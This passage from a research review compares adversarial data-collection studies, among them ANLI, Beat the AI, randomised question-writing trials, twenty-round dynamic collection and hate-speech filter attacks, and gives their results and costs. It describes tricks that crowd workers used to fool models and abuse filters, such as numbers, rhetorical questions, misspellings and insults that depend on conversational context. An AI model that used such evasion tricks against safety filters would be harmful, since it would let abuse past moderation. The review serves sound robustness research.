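| SNLI, Hard part | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Extra length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Training on ANLI clearly helped with numbers and antonyms and made almost no difference on the other tests. Nie and colleagues also say it helped with negation and word overlap. Their models beat much older ones on those tests, but so does RoBERTa trained without ANLI.

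The gain on numbers fits what the writers wrote about. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) reports that a linguist labelled all 3,200 development pairs by which of 40 types of reasoning determined the answer. The labelling took several hundred hours. Numbers mattered in 40.8% of the round 1 pairs, typically as dates and ages. For example, one passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." This was an entailment in 2019, when the original was 41 years old and the remake was 15.

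Williams and colleagues expected writers to abandon a trick once the next model had learned to handle it. The share of pairs in which numbers mattered fell by only 2.3 points between rounds 1 and 2, when the passages were of the same kind and the new models had trained on the first round's numerical examples. It then fell from 38.5% in round 2 to 20.3% in round 3, which introduced new genres. Numbers appear in 73% of the round 2 passages and 42% of those in round 3, so the choice of passages probably explains more of the decline than anything the models had learned.

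Inferences that the linguist classed as basic, such as negation, comparison and idiom, rose from 31.4% of pairs to 50.2%. In every round, about 60% of pairs involved knowledge from outside the passage or a judgement of what is plausible.

### Checking summaries and dialogue

An NLI model can also check whether a summary is faithful to its source, with the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. If an article reports that someone died aged 92 and the summary gives the age as 87, the model should not predict entailment. ANLI's writers worked on a different task, so this use tests the hardest kind of transfer.

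In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) assembled eleven datasets in which people had judged whether a text was consistent with its source. Five contain summaries, three contain dialogue, and the rest concern fact-checking and paraphrase. They trained the largest T5 on ANLI and used its probability of entailment as the consistency score. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

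The ANLI model averaged 81.5% over nine of the datasets. It scored between 77.9% and 89.4% on summaries, and 82.6%, 77.7% and 72.7% on the three dialogue sets. On the first dialogue set, a simple count of shared words did better, with 86.4%. Dialogue is difficult partly because people make personal remarks. For example, "I've never heard of stamps" has no support in an article about stamp collecting, but it isn't a factual claim about the subject either.

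ANLI training is therefore useful for another task, but this experiment can't show that the adversarial writing was responsible, because the closest competitors differed in method as well as training data. One, which averaged 81.4%, compared texts sentence by sentence. The other, which averaged 80.7%, generated questions and compared the answers.

Hosseini and colleagues later used the same eleven datasets to test T5 models trained on either MultiNLI or ANLI. The table shows AUC, and the figures for the summary and dialogue sets are averages of their separate results.

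| T5 version | Training data | Summaries | Dialogue | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | MultiNLI | 52.4 | 75.1 | 63.5 |
| 60 million parameters | ANLI | 51.1 | 52.7 | 51.8 |
| 770 million parameters | MultiNLI | 71.5 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| 770 million parameters | ANLI | 77.1 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| 11 billion parameters | MultiNLI | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| 11 billion parameters | ANLI | 81.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

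The result depends on model size. With ANLI, the smallest T5 did barely better than guessing, the middle one gained 3.6 points overall, and the largest did about equally well with either dataset. ANLI helped the two larger models on summaries and hurt them on dialogue. Training the largest T5 on MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI together gave 85.7%, more than any of the three alone, so ANLI seems to contribute something the others lack.

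Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversarial method. ANLI has less than half as many training pairs as MultiNLI, and its premises are whole passages rather than single sentences. Checking a summary involves comparing a claim with a long text, so ANLI's advantage on summaries may come from its longer premises. To isolate the method, researchers would have to give comparable writers the same passages and show only some of them a model's answers.

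### Current scores and the ceiling

ANLI remained difficult for large language models for several years. GPT-3 did little better than guessing in 2020. *Lost in Inference* tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on the round 3 development set, and even the largest, with 405 billion parameters, did not exceed 70%. All six did poorly without examples in the prompt and improved sharply with one or more.

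The newest results come from Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, a study of how to choose examples for a prompt. On round 3, Gemma 3 27B reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 66.8, Qwen 3 30B 64.1 and Phi-4 63.9, compared with 60 to 62 without examples. Each figure is the best of several prompt settings, which slightly inflates the scores. All three are small open models by 2026 standards, so these results provide little evidence about how the leading models would perform. Developers rarely report results on this test. *Lost in Inference* found that GPT-3's release was the only major one to include an NLI score.

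A score of 100% is unrealistic because people disagree about some of the labels. In round 3 of ANLI, checkers agreed with the writer's label 83.9% of the time, close to the 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI. The ANLI figure probably covers only pairs that had already passed the check, so agreement across all submitted pairs was likely lower.

A person who labelled like the checkers would score about 84% on round 3. A model could do better by predicting what most people would choose, but some labels are wrong. The linguist who labelled the development sets for Williams and colleagues rejected 2.2% to 3.3% of the labels and marked other pairs as open to more than one answer. A few labels are also out of date. In 2026 the two *Toolbox Murders* films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that works from today's date will give a different answer from the recorded label.

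Not all disagreement over NLI labels comes from carelessness. *VariErr NLI (2024)*, which tries to separate annotation errors from legitimate differences of opinion, cites an earlier study that had 50 people relabel each of nearly 500 NLI pairs and found that noise could not explain their disagreements. In *Lost in Inference*, each of 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama got "wrong" was open to interpretation to some degree. That analysis relied on 100 human labels per pair, which the researchers had for SNLI and MultiNLI but not for ANLI. Selecting pairs that fool a model may make the problem worse in ANLI, because ambiguous pairs are more likely to do so. The same bias affects Humanity's Last Exam. Still, disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the tested models, at 70% or below, and individual checkers, at about 84%.

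Nie and colleagues propose collecting another round of examples once models master a test. Facebook AI Research, where most of them worked, extended the method with Dynabench, a public web platform on which people write examples against live models. It opened in 2020 with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Other researchers have since used the procedure for more than three rounds.

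## A randomised trial of adversarial question writing

Reading comprehension studies offer better evidence of what the live model contributed than the comparisons between ANLI and MultiNLI, which left that question unresolved. One team collected questions written against three models of increasing strength. Another team then randomly assigned writers to work with or without a model.

### Three models to beat

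In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected 36,000 adversarial questions, 12,000 against each of three models trained on SQuAD. The models' exact-match (EM) scores on SQuAD were 65.5 for BiDAF, 82.7 for BERT and 86.9 for RoBERTa. BiDAF is the network that Jia and Liang had retrained on their added sentences.

A writer read a Wikipedia passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then gave its own answer. A program calculated the F1 score between the two answers, and the model won if the score was above 40%. For example, if the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the F1 was 80% and the model won. The writer tried again until the model lost, and only the questions it lost on entered the dataset, unlike in ANLI.

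Each task paid $2.00 for up to five winning questions. The table shows how writing them became harder with the stronger models. The last two columns come from other workers, who tried to answer the test questions.

| Model in the loop | Questions that beat it | Mean time per task | Implied hourly pay | Answerable | Human EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 552 seconds | $13.05 | 88.0% | 62.6 |
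| BERT | 47.1% | 722 seconds | $9.97 | 85.4% | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 686 seconds | $10.49 | 82.6% | 58.7 |

The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, including worker training and checks. A question counted as answerable if at least one of three checkers gave the same answer as the writer. Bartolo and colleagues applied this check only to the development and test questions. For the training questions, they reviewed only samples of each worker's output, so some of those questions probably have wrong or disputed answers.

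The team also retrained each model on the same SQuAD data with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. By construction, the original BERT had an EM of zero on the test questions written against it. The retrained BERTs averaged 18.9, compared with 16.1 for RoBERTa and 11.6 for BiDAF on the questions written against those models. Some of the questions therefore exploited quirks of one training run rather than a weakness of the model type.

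### Training on one set and testing on another

Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from each set, and on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows RoBERTa's exact match (EM) scores. NaturalQuestions consists of real search queries, and DROP is the dataset of counting and comparison questions for which Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets.

| Training questions | Test: against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | DROP |
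|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 37.7 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 68.6 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
| Against BiDAF | 48.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 64.8 | 48.4 | 44.5 |
| Against BERT | 45.4 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 59.5 | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| Against RoBERTa | 41.4 | 38.4 | 30.2 | 56.2 | 43.6 | 41.2 |

Training RoBERTa on any of the adversarial sets prepared it for the others much better than training on SQuAD did. On test questions written against RoBERTa, it scored 29.0 after training on questions written against the weaker BiDAF, and 30.2 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself, so adversarial data remains useful when a better model appears. BiDAF, however, learned little from adversarial data. After training on 10,000 questions written against it, it scored only 5.3 on test questions of the same kind. Its EM on SQuAD was 11.5, compared with 40.9 after training on SQuAD.

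On SQuAD itself, RoBERTa scored 3.8 points lower when trained on questions written to fool BiDAF than when trained on SQuAD, and 12.4 points lower when trained on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Questions written against stronger models resembled ordinary questions less. On NaturalQuestions, training on the BiDAF set gave higher scores than training on SQuAD, by 4.5 points for RoBERTa and 1.3 for BERT. These are averages over ten runs, and the scores of SQuAD-trained RoBERTa varied a lot on this test, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The gains on DROP were far larger, at 16 to 20 points, but DROP's makers had also used BiDAF to reject easy questions.

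The losses on SQuAD disappeared when RoBERTa trained on the full SQuAD training set, about 88,000 questions, plus one set of adversarial questions. It then scored between 73.5 and 73.9 on SQuAD, up from 73.2 without them. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa raised its exact-match score on that set's test questions from 16.1 to 34.7. Someone who already has a large ordinary dataset can therefore add adversarial questions with little risk of lowering performance on it.

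These comparisons use the same passages and equal numbers of questions, but different writers. Other workers had written the SQuAD questions years earlier, under different instructions and pay. Bartolo and colleagues also screened their workers with a qualification test, and better writers might produce better training data even without a model to write against.

### Assigning the writers at random

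Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this difference. Kaushik had earlier led the work on edited film reviews. This time the researchers assigned 741 question writers at random to one of three groups:

- one group tried to fool a BERT model;
- one tried to fool an ELECTRA model;
- one wrote questions without a model.

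Random assignment should make skill, effort and taste in questions about equal across the groups at the start. If models trained on the resulting datasets then differ, the cause is most likely the way the writers worked. But writers who faced a model both saw its answers and had a financial reason to defeat it, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

Writers earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000. It produced more than 150,000 question-answer pairs, at about 33 cents each. The researchers used far fewer pairs for training because they wanted to compare sets of equal size drawn from the same passages.

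They matched the sets passage by passage. Let k_c be the number of questions about passage c that fooled the model. The three training sets were then:

- the "fooled" set, with all k_c of those questions;
- the "random" set, with k_c questions drawn from everything that writers facing the model had written about the passage, whether or not the question fooled it;
- the standard set, with k_c questions about the passage by writers who had no model.

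Suppose writers facing BERT submit ten questions about each of three passages, and they fool it with three questions about the first passage, one about the second and none about the third. Each training set then gets that many questions about each passage, so its total size is four, the sum of the k_c, although the writers submitted thirty questions. This makes the comparison fair, but it also gives more weight to passages on which the model was easy to fool, so the standard set is not quite what an ordinary project would collect.

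Equal size also doesn't mean equal cost. If a share f of the questions fools the model, the writers' pay for one fooling question is

0.15 / f + 0.15

dollars, since the buyer also pays for the failures. With f at one quarter, an invented figure, this comes to 75 cents. A question for the random set would cost about 19 cents on average, and a standard question 15 cents at the same base rate. The money for one fooling question would then buy five standard ones, so the matched comparison is generous to the fooled set.

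### Better on adversarial tests, worse on ordinary ones

Kaushik and colleagues tested the trained models on the three adversarial sets from *Beat the AI*, which came from other writers. RoBERTa scored 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 EM higher when trained on the questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on the standard set. This is a gain at the second distance, on other adversarial sets, and better writers or different passages can't explain it. It also didn't depend on training the model that the writers had tried to fool.

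The ordinary test data came from the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 contest in which systems answered questions from many sources, including news stories, school textbooks and biomedical papers. After training on the fooled set, BERT scored significantly lower on nine of the twelve datasets than after training on standard questions, and more than ten points lower on seven of those. On BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, its EM was 23.5 with the fooled set and 35.1 with the standard set, so it answered about a third fewer questions correctly.

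DROP was the exception for RoBERTa, which did better there when trained on the fooled set. That fits the results from *Beat the AI*, but it isn't really evidence of transfer to ordinary questions, because DROP's questions also had to be ones that a model answered incorrectly.

The MRQA scores are averages over ten runs with different seeds. Averaging matters because the same model trained twice on the same questions can score noticeably differently on data from other sources. In *Beat the AI*, most of the standard deviations for BERT and RoBERTa were between 0.5 and 2.5 EM. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.9. The 11.6-point gap on BioASQ is therefore far too large to be explained by the choice of seeds, but a one-point gap could be.

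The two studies disagree less than they seem to. *Beat the AI* also found losses on SQuAD, and it tested only one other dataset of questions collected without a model. On that dataset, BERT scored 49.9 after training on the questions written against BERT and 52.9 after training on SQuAD. The trial found the same tendency on a much broader set of tests, often with larger losses.

### Why the failed attempts help

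The random set made better training data than the set of questions that fooled the model. The same writers produced both sets, working for the same bonus, so the difference must come from throwing away the questions the model got right.

One likely reason is that this selection turns useful clues into misleading ones. Suppose a model answers every "who" question with the nearest name in the passage and is right on 80 out of 100 questions. The fooled set contains only the other 20, where the nearest name is always wrong. A model trained on those 20 can learn to avoid the nearest name, which would make it wrong on most ordinary questions. In a random sample, the nearest name is still right about 80% of the time, and there are enough exceptions to show that the clue sometimes fails.

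Selecting questions that fool the model also selects for the writers' own mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 questions have a wrong reference answer and the model answers 20 others incorrectly. A wrong reference answer nearly always makes the model look wrong, so these 5 questions make up about 20% of those that appear to fool the model, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Nie and colleagues found the reverse for ANLI, but on tests that favoured verified errors. The trial's result implies that buyers of adversarial writing should keep the failed attempts, which is also much cheaper, but not that failed attempts are better than standard questions.

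### What the bonus did to the questions

A writer who earns twice as much for a question that fools the model will look for a reliable trick. In the trial, writers who faced a model more often wrote questions that require numerical reasoning than those who did not. ANLI's writers had similarly relied on dates and ages.

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, confirmed the shift in a different setting. They also assigned writers at random, but asked for multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, including children's stories, magazine articles and law school entrance exams. They paid much more, at $2.00 per question plus $1.00 if it fooled the model, UnifiedQA. Writers could submit a question anyway after three failed attempts to fool the model.

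Sugawara and colleagues collected 4,340 questions, half of them from writers trying to fool a model. These adversarial writers asked more questions beginning "how many", and more generic ones that would fit any passage, such as "Which of the following is correct?" Writers working without a model produced a more even mix of question types, with more "why" and "how" questions. They concluded that adversarial collection tends to concentrate questions in a few types, and that writers easily learn that numbers confuse the model.

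The adversarial questions were also harder for eight models that weren't used to collect them. These models averaged 81.6% on the standard questions and 67.4% on the adversarial ones, while human accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%, so the writers had found real weaknesses that several models shared. But many of the adversarial questions involved counting, so the test measures a narrower ability than its difficulty suggests.

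*Beat the AI* reached the more favourable conclusion that a model in the loop makes questions more diverse. Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each set by what a reader needs to answer them. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions and 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions used more paraphrase, more outside knowledge and more steps of reasoning, and fewer of their answers were dates, names or numbers. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a question can require arithmetic without having a number as its answer. The comparison group also matters, because SQuAD is so literal that almost any new set of questions might look varied beside it. In NaturalQuestions, 42% of answers were stated almost word for word. The two randomised studies are better evidence about the effect of the model because they compared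 questions from the same pool of writers.

The types of question people write also depend on the model they are trying to fool. Comparisons, such as asking which of two officials took office earlier, made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF, but 1% of those against BERT and 3% of those against RoBERTa. Comparisons make up 60% of the DROP questions in the sample, which may be why training on the BiDAF set gave the best results on DROP.

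A shift in question types is enough to produce a gain on one test and a loss on another. The overall change in accuracy on a test is

Σ p_t × g_t

where p_t is the share of type t among the test questions and g_t is the change in accuracy on that type. Suppose adversarial training adds 15 points on numerical questions and costs 5 points on all others. If 40% of an adversarial test is numerical, accuracy rises by 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. If 10% of an ordinary test is numerical, accuracy falls by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3 points. These figures are invented, and the trial did not establish how much of its result comes from the mix of types. But they show that a model can do better on adversarial tests and worse on ordinary ones without having become more or less robust in any general sense.

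### How far the trial reaches

The trial covers one round of collection. Nie and colleagues retrained their models on new data between rounds, but the writers in this trial faced the same two models throughout, so they could still earn bonuses in the seventh month with a trick that had worked in the first.

The trial also covers only one task, finding an answer in a Wikipedia passage. Workers who write hypotheses or abusive messages may have more ways to fool a model than workers whose answer has to be a stretch of words in the text. The models date from 2020 or earlier, and the researchers trained them directly on the collected questions. Current models were trained on far more text and often answer questions without task-specific training, so losses of ten points may not recur. The same design would still work with current models and would show whether they do.

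### A smaller study with the opposite result

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a replication, though it mainly studies programs that suggest questions to writers. Two of its twenty experimental settings had no such program. Writers worked alone in one and earned a bonus for beating an ELECTRA model in the other. The researchers assigned writers to settings at random, drew all passages from the same pool, and collected 2,000 training questions in each setting. They then trained a new ELECTRA model on each set of questions. The table gives each model's F1, with the average over the twelve MRQA datasets in the last column.

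| Training questions | Median time per question | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 57.2 seconds | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Written against a model | 61.5 seconds | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |

The gains on adversarial sets agree with the trial, but the MRQA results contradict it, because models trained on the adversarial questions did better on all twelve datasets. ELECTRA gained 5.4 points of F1 on BioASQ, where BERT had lost 11.6 points of EM in the trial.

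The most important difference may be how rarely the writers fooled the model. It had been trained on SQuAD, the three sets from *Beat the AI* and machine-written adversarial questions, and only 1.86% of the questions written against it, about 37 of 2,000, were verified model errors. Nobody removed the questions that the model could answer, so the adversarial set consists almost entirely of failed attempts to fool it. That makes the set much closer to the random set in the trial than to the fooled set.

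The new result is also less secure. Bartolo and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between seeds. Two datasets, DROP and SearchQA, account for over 40% of the total gain, and without them the average gain falls from 6.8 points to 4.7. On SearchQA, F1 rose from 16.5 to 36.6, but scores across all twenty settings ranged from 16.5 to 37.4 with no clear pattern, and the comparison happened to be between the lowest score and the second highest. The researchers also chose the final version of each model partly by its score on adversarial development questions, which may have favoured the adversarial training set.

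Even so, ten smaller gains in the same direction are hard to dismiss, and adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to both sets still left a gain of 4.0 points on MRQA. SQuAD performance was then slightly better with the adversarial questions, at 89.3 against 88.9. Excluding bonuses, the adversarial questions cost little more, since the median one took only 7.5% longer to write. Each verified error, however, took about 81 minutes of writing, or about $20 at $15 an hour, so a test set made only of such errors would have been very expensive.

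Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial writing helps most when there is little data, because the questions are more varied. That could explain why their result differs from that of the trial, which used larger training sets. However, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) found the reverse over twenty rounds of collection, with standard data ahead at first and adversarial data ahead later.

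## Repeated rounds: entailment and hate speech

The randomised trial of question writing covered only one round, so its writers could keep using any trick that worked. If researchers retrain the model often enough, old tricks should stop earning bonuses, and writers should have to find new ones until the data covers most of the task. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) used three rounds, while Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran twenty for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

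### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Twenty rounds at ANLI's scale would be slow and very expensive, so the researchers made the task smaller. They had workers write hypotheses about only ten paragraphs of science, biography, history and narrative from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. They also merged the neutral and contradiction labels, so the only question was whether a hypothesis definitely follows from the paragraph. With so few premises, a model can improve quickly, and each round took about a day.

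More than 100 workers wrote for each of three methods:

- no model;
- a fixed model, which was a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER;
- an updated model, which started out as the same RoBERTa but learned from all the group's examples after every round.

Workers wrote ten hypotheses at a time about one paragraph. Those working against a model saw its answer to each hypothesis and earned a bonus for every verified model error. In the last round, a worker without a model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". Another worker got the updated model to answer incorrectly with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts."

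Each method produced 550 hypotheses a round, or 11,000 over all rounds. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis. If they disagreed, two more voted, and the hypothesis was kept only if four of the five agreed. This left 7,684 hypotheses written without a model, 7,102 written against the fixed model and 6,911 written against the updated one.

Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 test examples, and five other NLI researchers wrote 320. They worked without a model in the loop but used the same ten paragraphs as the training data. Wallace and colleagues dropped 21 examples that too many workers labelled differently. Individual workers labelled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

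### When adversarial data moves ahead

For the first four rounds, a model trained on the standard data had the highest accuracy. After that, additional standard data helped little, while additional adversarial data continued to improve accuracy. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the updated-model data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, which implies about 79% for the standard-data model. The model trained on the fixed-model data scored between these two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

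This result could explain why a single round did badly in the trial, but the four-round figure doesn't apply to other projects. Four rounds produced 2,200 hypotheses, or 220 about each paragraph, whereas SNLI's workers wrote three per caption. A project with thousands of passages would need hundreds of thousands of examples to cover each one as thoroughly. If only the total number of examples mattered, ANLI's first round, with nearly 17,000, would be far past the crossover.

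### Does the lead survive the price?

An adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one because it took longer to write and check, so the budget for eight standard rounds buys four adversarial ones. After four rounds, adversarial data still gave worse results than an equal amount of standard data. Standard data is therefore the better purchase for any budget up to the price of eight standard rounds, assuming that adding more of it doesn't hurt results.

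Twenty standard rounds should be compared with ten adversarial rounds, which use the same budget. The adversarial data still leads in that comparison if its last ten rounds added less than the final accuracy gap of about 5.5 points. Wallace and colleagues conclude from their accuracy curves that a few adversarial examples are better value than many standard ones. This is plausible for RoBERTa, because its accuracy had levelled off as standard data was added.

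The benefit is less clear for other models. The researchers also trained ALBERT, a newer model that none of the writers had faced, on each dataset. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The datasets rank in the same order as they did for RoBERTa, so the adversarial examples did more than exploit one model's quirks. However, the updated-model data leads the standard data by only 2.7 points.

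Twenty rounds against the updated model raised ALBERT's accuracy by 16.7 points, compared with 14.0 for twenty standard rounds. Updating the model accounts for less than half of this 2.7-point difference, since data collected against a fixed model was 1.2 points behind the updated-model data. If adversarial data cost twice as much as standard data, the budget for twenty standard rounds would buy ten adversarial rounds. Those ten would need to raise accuracy by 14.0 points, or 84% of the twenty-round gain, to match the standard data. The paper doesn't report ALBERT's accuracy after ten rounds.

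### How the writing changed

The table compares equal-sized random samples from the three datasets. Similarity measures how closely each hypothesis resembles its nearest neighbour, so lower numbers mean more varied writing.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
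| Similarity to nearest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Mean length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailments among pairs with high word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The differences are small but mostly in the expected direction. Writers who faced the fixed model produced examples that were the most similar to one another, which is consistent with reusing tricks that had worked. Those who faced the updated model produced the least similar examples. Sentence structure became more complex from round to round only when the model was updated.

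The improvement in artifacts is smaller than it looks because the label balance also differs. Contradictions made up 58.5% of the standard data and 54.6% of the updated-model data, so always guessing "contradiction" would do better on the standard data. A hypothesis-only model beat that guess by about 17 points on the standard data, 13 on the fixed-model data and 15 on the updated-model data. By this measure, twenty rounds of updating removed very little of the information about labels in the writers' phrasing.

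### Outside the ten paragraphs

The gains did not extend to other premises. Wallace and colleagues tested the three final models on MultiNLI and on HANS, a set of pairs designed to catch models that take shared words as a sign of entailment. All three scored about the same as the original RoBERTa, which was not trained on any of the new data.

The original model had already trained on all of MultiNLI, so 7,000 hypotheses about ten paragraphs may have added little. Twenty rounds on thousands of different premises might produce gains that transfer, but this experiment provides no evidence that they would. The 26% reduction in errors was on new hypotheses about familiar text.

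### Three rounds against an abuse filter

Resistance to attack is useful in itself in abuse detection, because people who post abuse often try to get past filters. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. They could score up to five points, with two tries at each, and after the first round they had to fool both the original model and the latest one.

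The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Workers earned no money for points but received bonuses for good effort. The paper does not report how much they were paid.

Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages. For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a model. The researchers added nine safe messages from ordinary chat for every offensive one. The table shows F1 for detecting offensive messages.

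| Training data added to the Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | Messages written without a model | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| 3,000 written without a model | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial round 1 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| Adversarial rounds 1 and 2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 55.5 |
| Adversarial rounds 1 to 3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original model scored zero on the adversarial test by design, since every message in it had fooled that model. With the same number of new offensive messages, adversarial training did 25.8 points better than standard training on the adversarial test but about four points worse on each of the other two. Each additional round increased the performance loss on Wikipedia comments.

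The final model detected 86.1% of the offensive Wikipedia comments, up from 81.5%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. A likely reason is that the task had workers write only abuse that looked harmless, without any examples of the reverse, so the new data mostly trained the model to flag more text.

Dinan and colleagues then let workers attack the third-round model with replies in a conversation, and the average score rose again to 2.89. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is harmless on its own but insulting as a reply to someone who says they love to read. Three rounds had made the model harder to fool with single messages, but much of that resistance disappeared when the messages were replies in a conversation.

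### Trained annotators attack in both directions

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to write both hateful and harmless texts that would deceive a model. They started with a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 texts from eleven existing datasets. Over four rounds the annotators added 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

The annotators' instructions changed over the rounds. In round 1 they relied on their own ideas. In round 2 they received a list of known weaknesses, such as rhetorical questions, misspellings and statements that quote hate to oppose it. In rounds 3 and 4 they took ideas from real hateful posts, which they had to alter substantially. From round 2 on, half of the entries were versions of other entries, changed so that the correct label was different, for example by replacing a protected group with the local council. Annotators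 wrote these edits without seeing the model's answers, as Gardner and colleagues recommend.

Twenty trained annotators did the work, ten for twelve weeks and ten for four, at £16 an hour. The paper doesn't report their total hours or the total cost. If they had averaged 20 hours a week, an assumption made here only for illustration, their pay would have been about £51,000, or £1.24 per entry. That would cover writing, checking, training and meetings, but not the two experts who supervised them.

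| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Model errors, all entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Model errors, hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Model errors, other entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

The model's error rate halved by round 3 and then stayed level. This is a rough measure of progress, because the annotators became more skilled while their task kept changing. The fall between rounds 1 and 2 may partly reflect the new edits, which annotators had not reworked to fool the model. Over the whole project, threats were the easiest kind of hate to detect, with an error rate of 18.2%, and support for hateful groups or events was the hardest, at 55.4%.

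### One change in method did most of the work

Vidgen and colleagues also tested models on held-out entries from each round. In round 2 they noticed that accuracy dropped substantially on entries by annotators who were not in the training data, so they drew about half of each test set from such annotators. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
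|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| The same, with round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| The same, with rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| The same, with rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 alone | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Adding round 1 to the training data doubled the score on the round 1 test set but did not help on rounds 3 and 4. Training on ANLI's first round had also done little for scores on its third. Adding round 2 then raised the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by about 14 points each, and adding round 3 raised them almost no further.

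Training on round 2 alone worked about as well on the last two rounds as training on all the earlier data combined. Round 2 has no more entries than the other rounds, so its value probably comes from the new instructions. It was the first round with label-changing edits, the list of weaknesses, and equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful entries. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three changes or show how much the live model contributed to any of them. Unlike the study by Dinan and colleagues, it also had no group that wrote without a model.

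*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* comes closer to an answer. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) built a German dataset, GAHD, in four rounds, and used a different method in each:

- Round 1: annotators wrote their own attacks.
- Round 2: they mostly checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English examples that had fooled the German model.
- Round 3: they checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hateful, nearly all of them false alarms.
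- Round 4: they edited difficult examples so that the label changed.

To compare the methods, the researchers added 800 examples from one round at a time to the same ordinary training data. They tested the models on the German version of HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, where the original model got 76.8% of cases right. The four rounds changed this by +2.8, +1.2, −2.1 and +1.3 points respectively. A mixture of 800 examples from all four rounds added 9.8 points, and the entire training set of 7,701 examples added 12.2.

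About a tenth of the data, when drawn from all four rounds, gave 80% of the gain, partly because the rounds balanced each other. Round 2 was 74% hateful and made the model more likely to label text as hateful, while round 3 was almost entirely harmless and made it less likely to do so. In this experiment, variety of method mattered much more than the number of examples, and repeating the first method would probably have achieved less.

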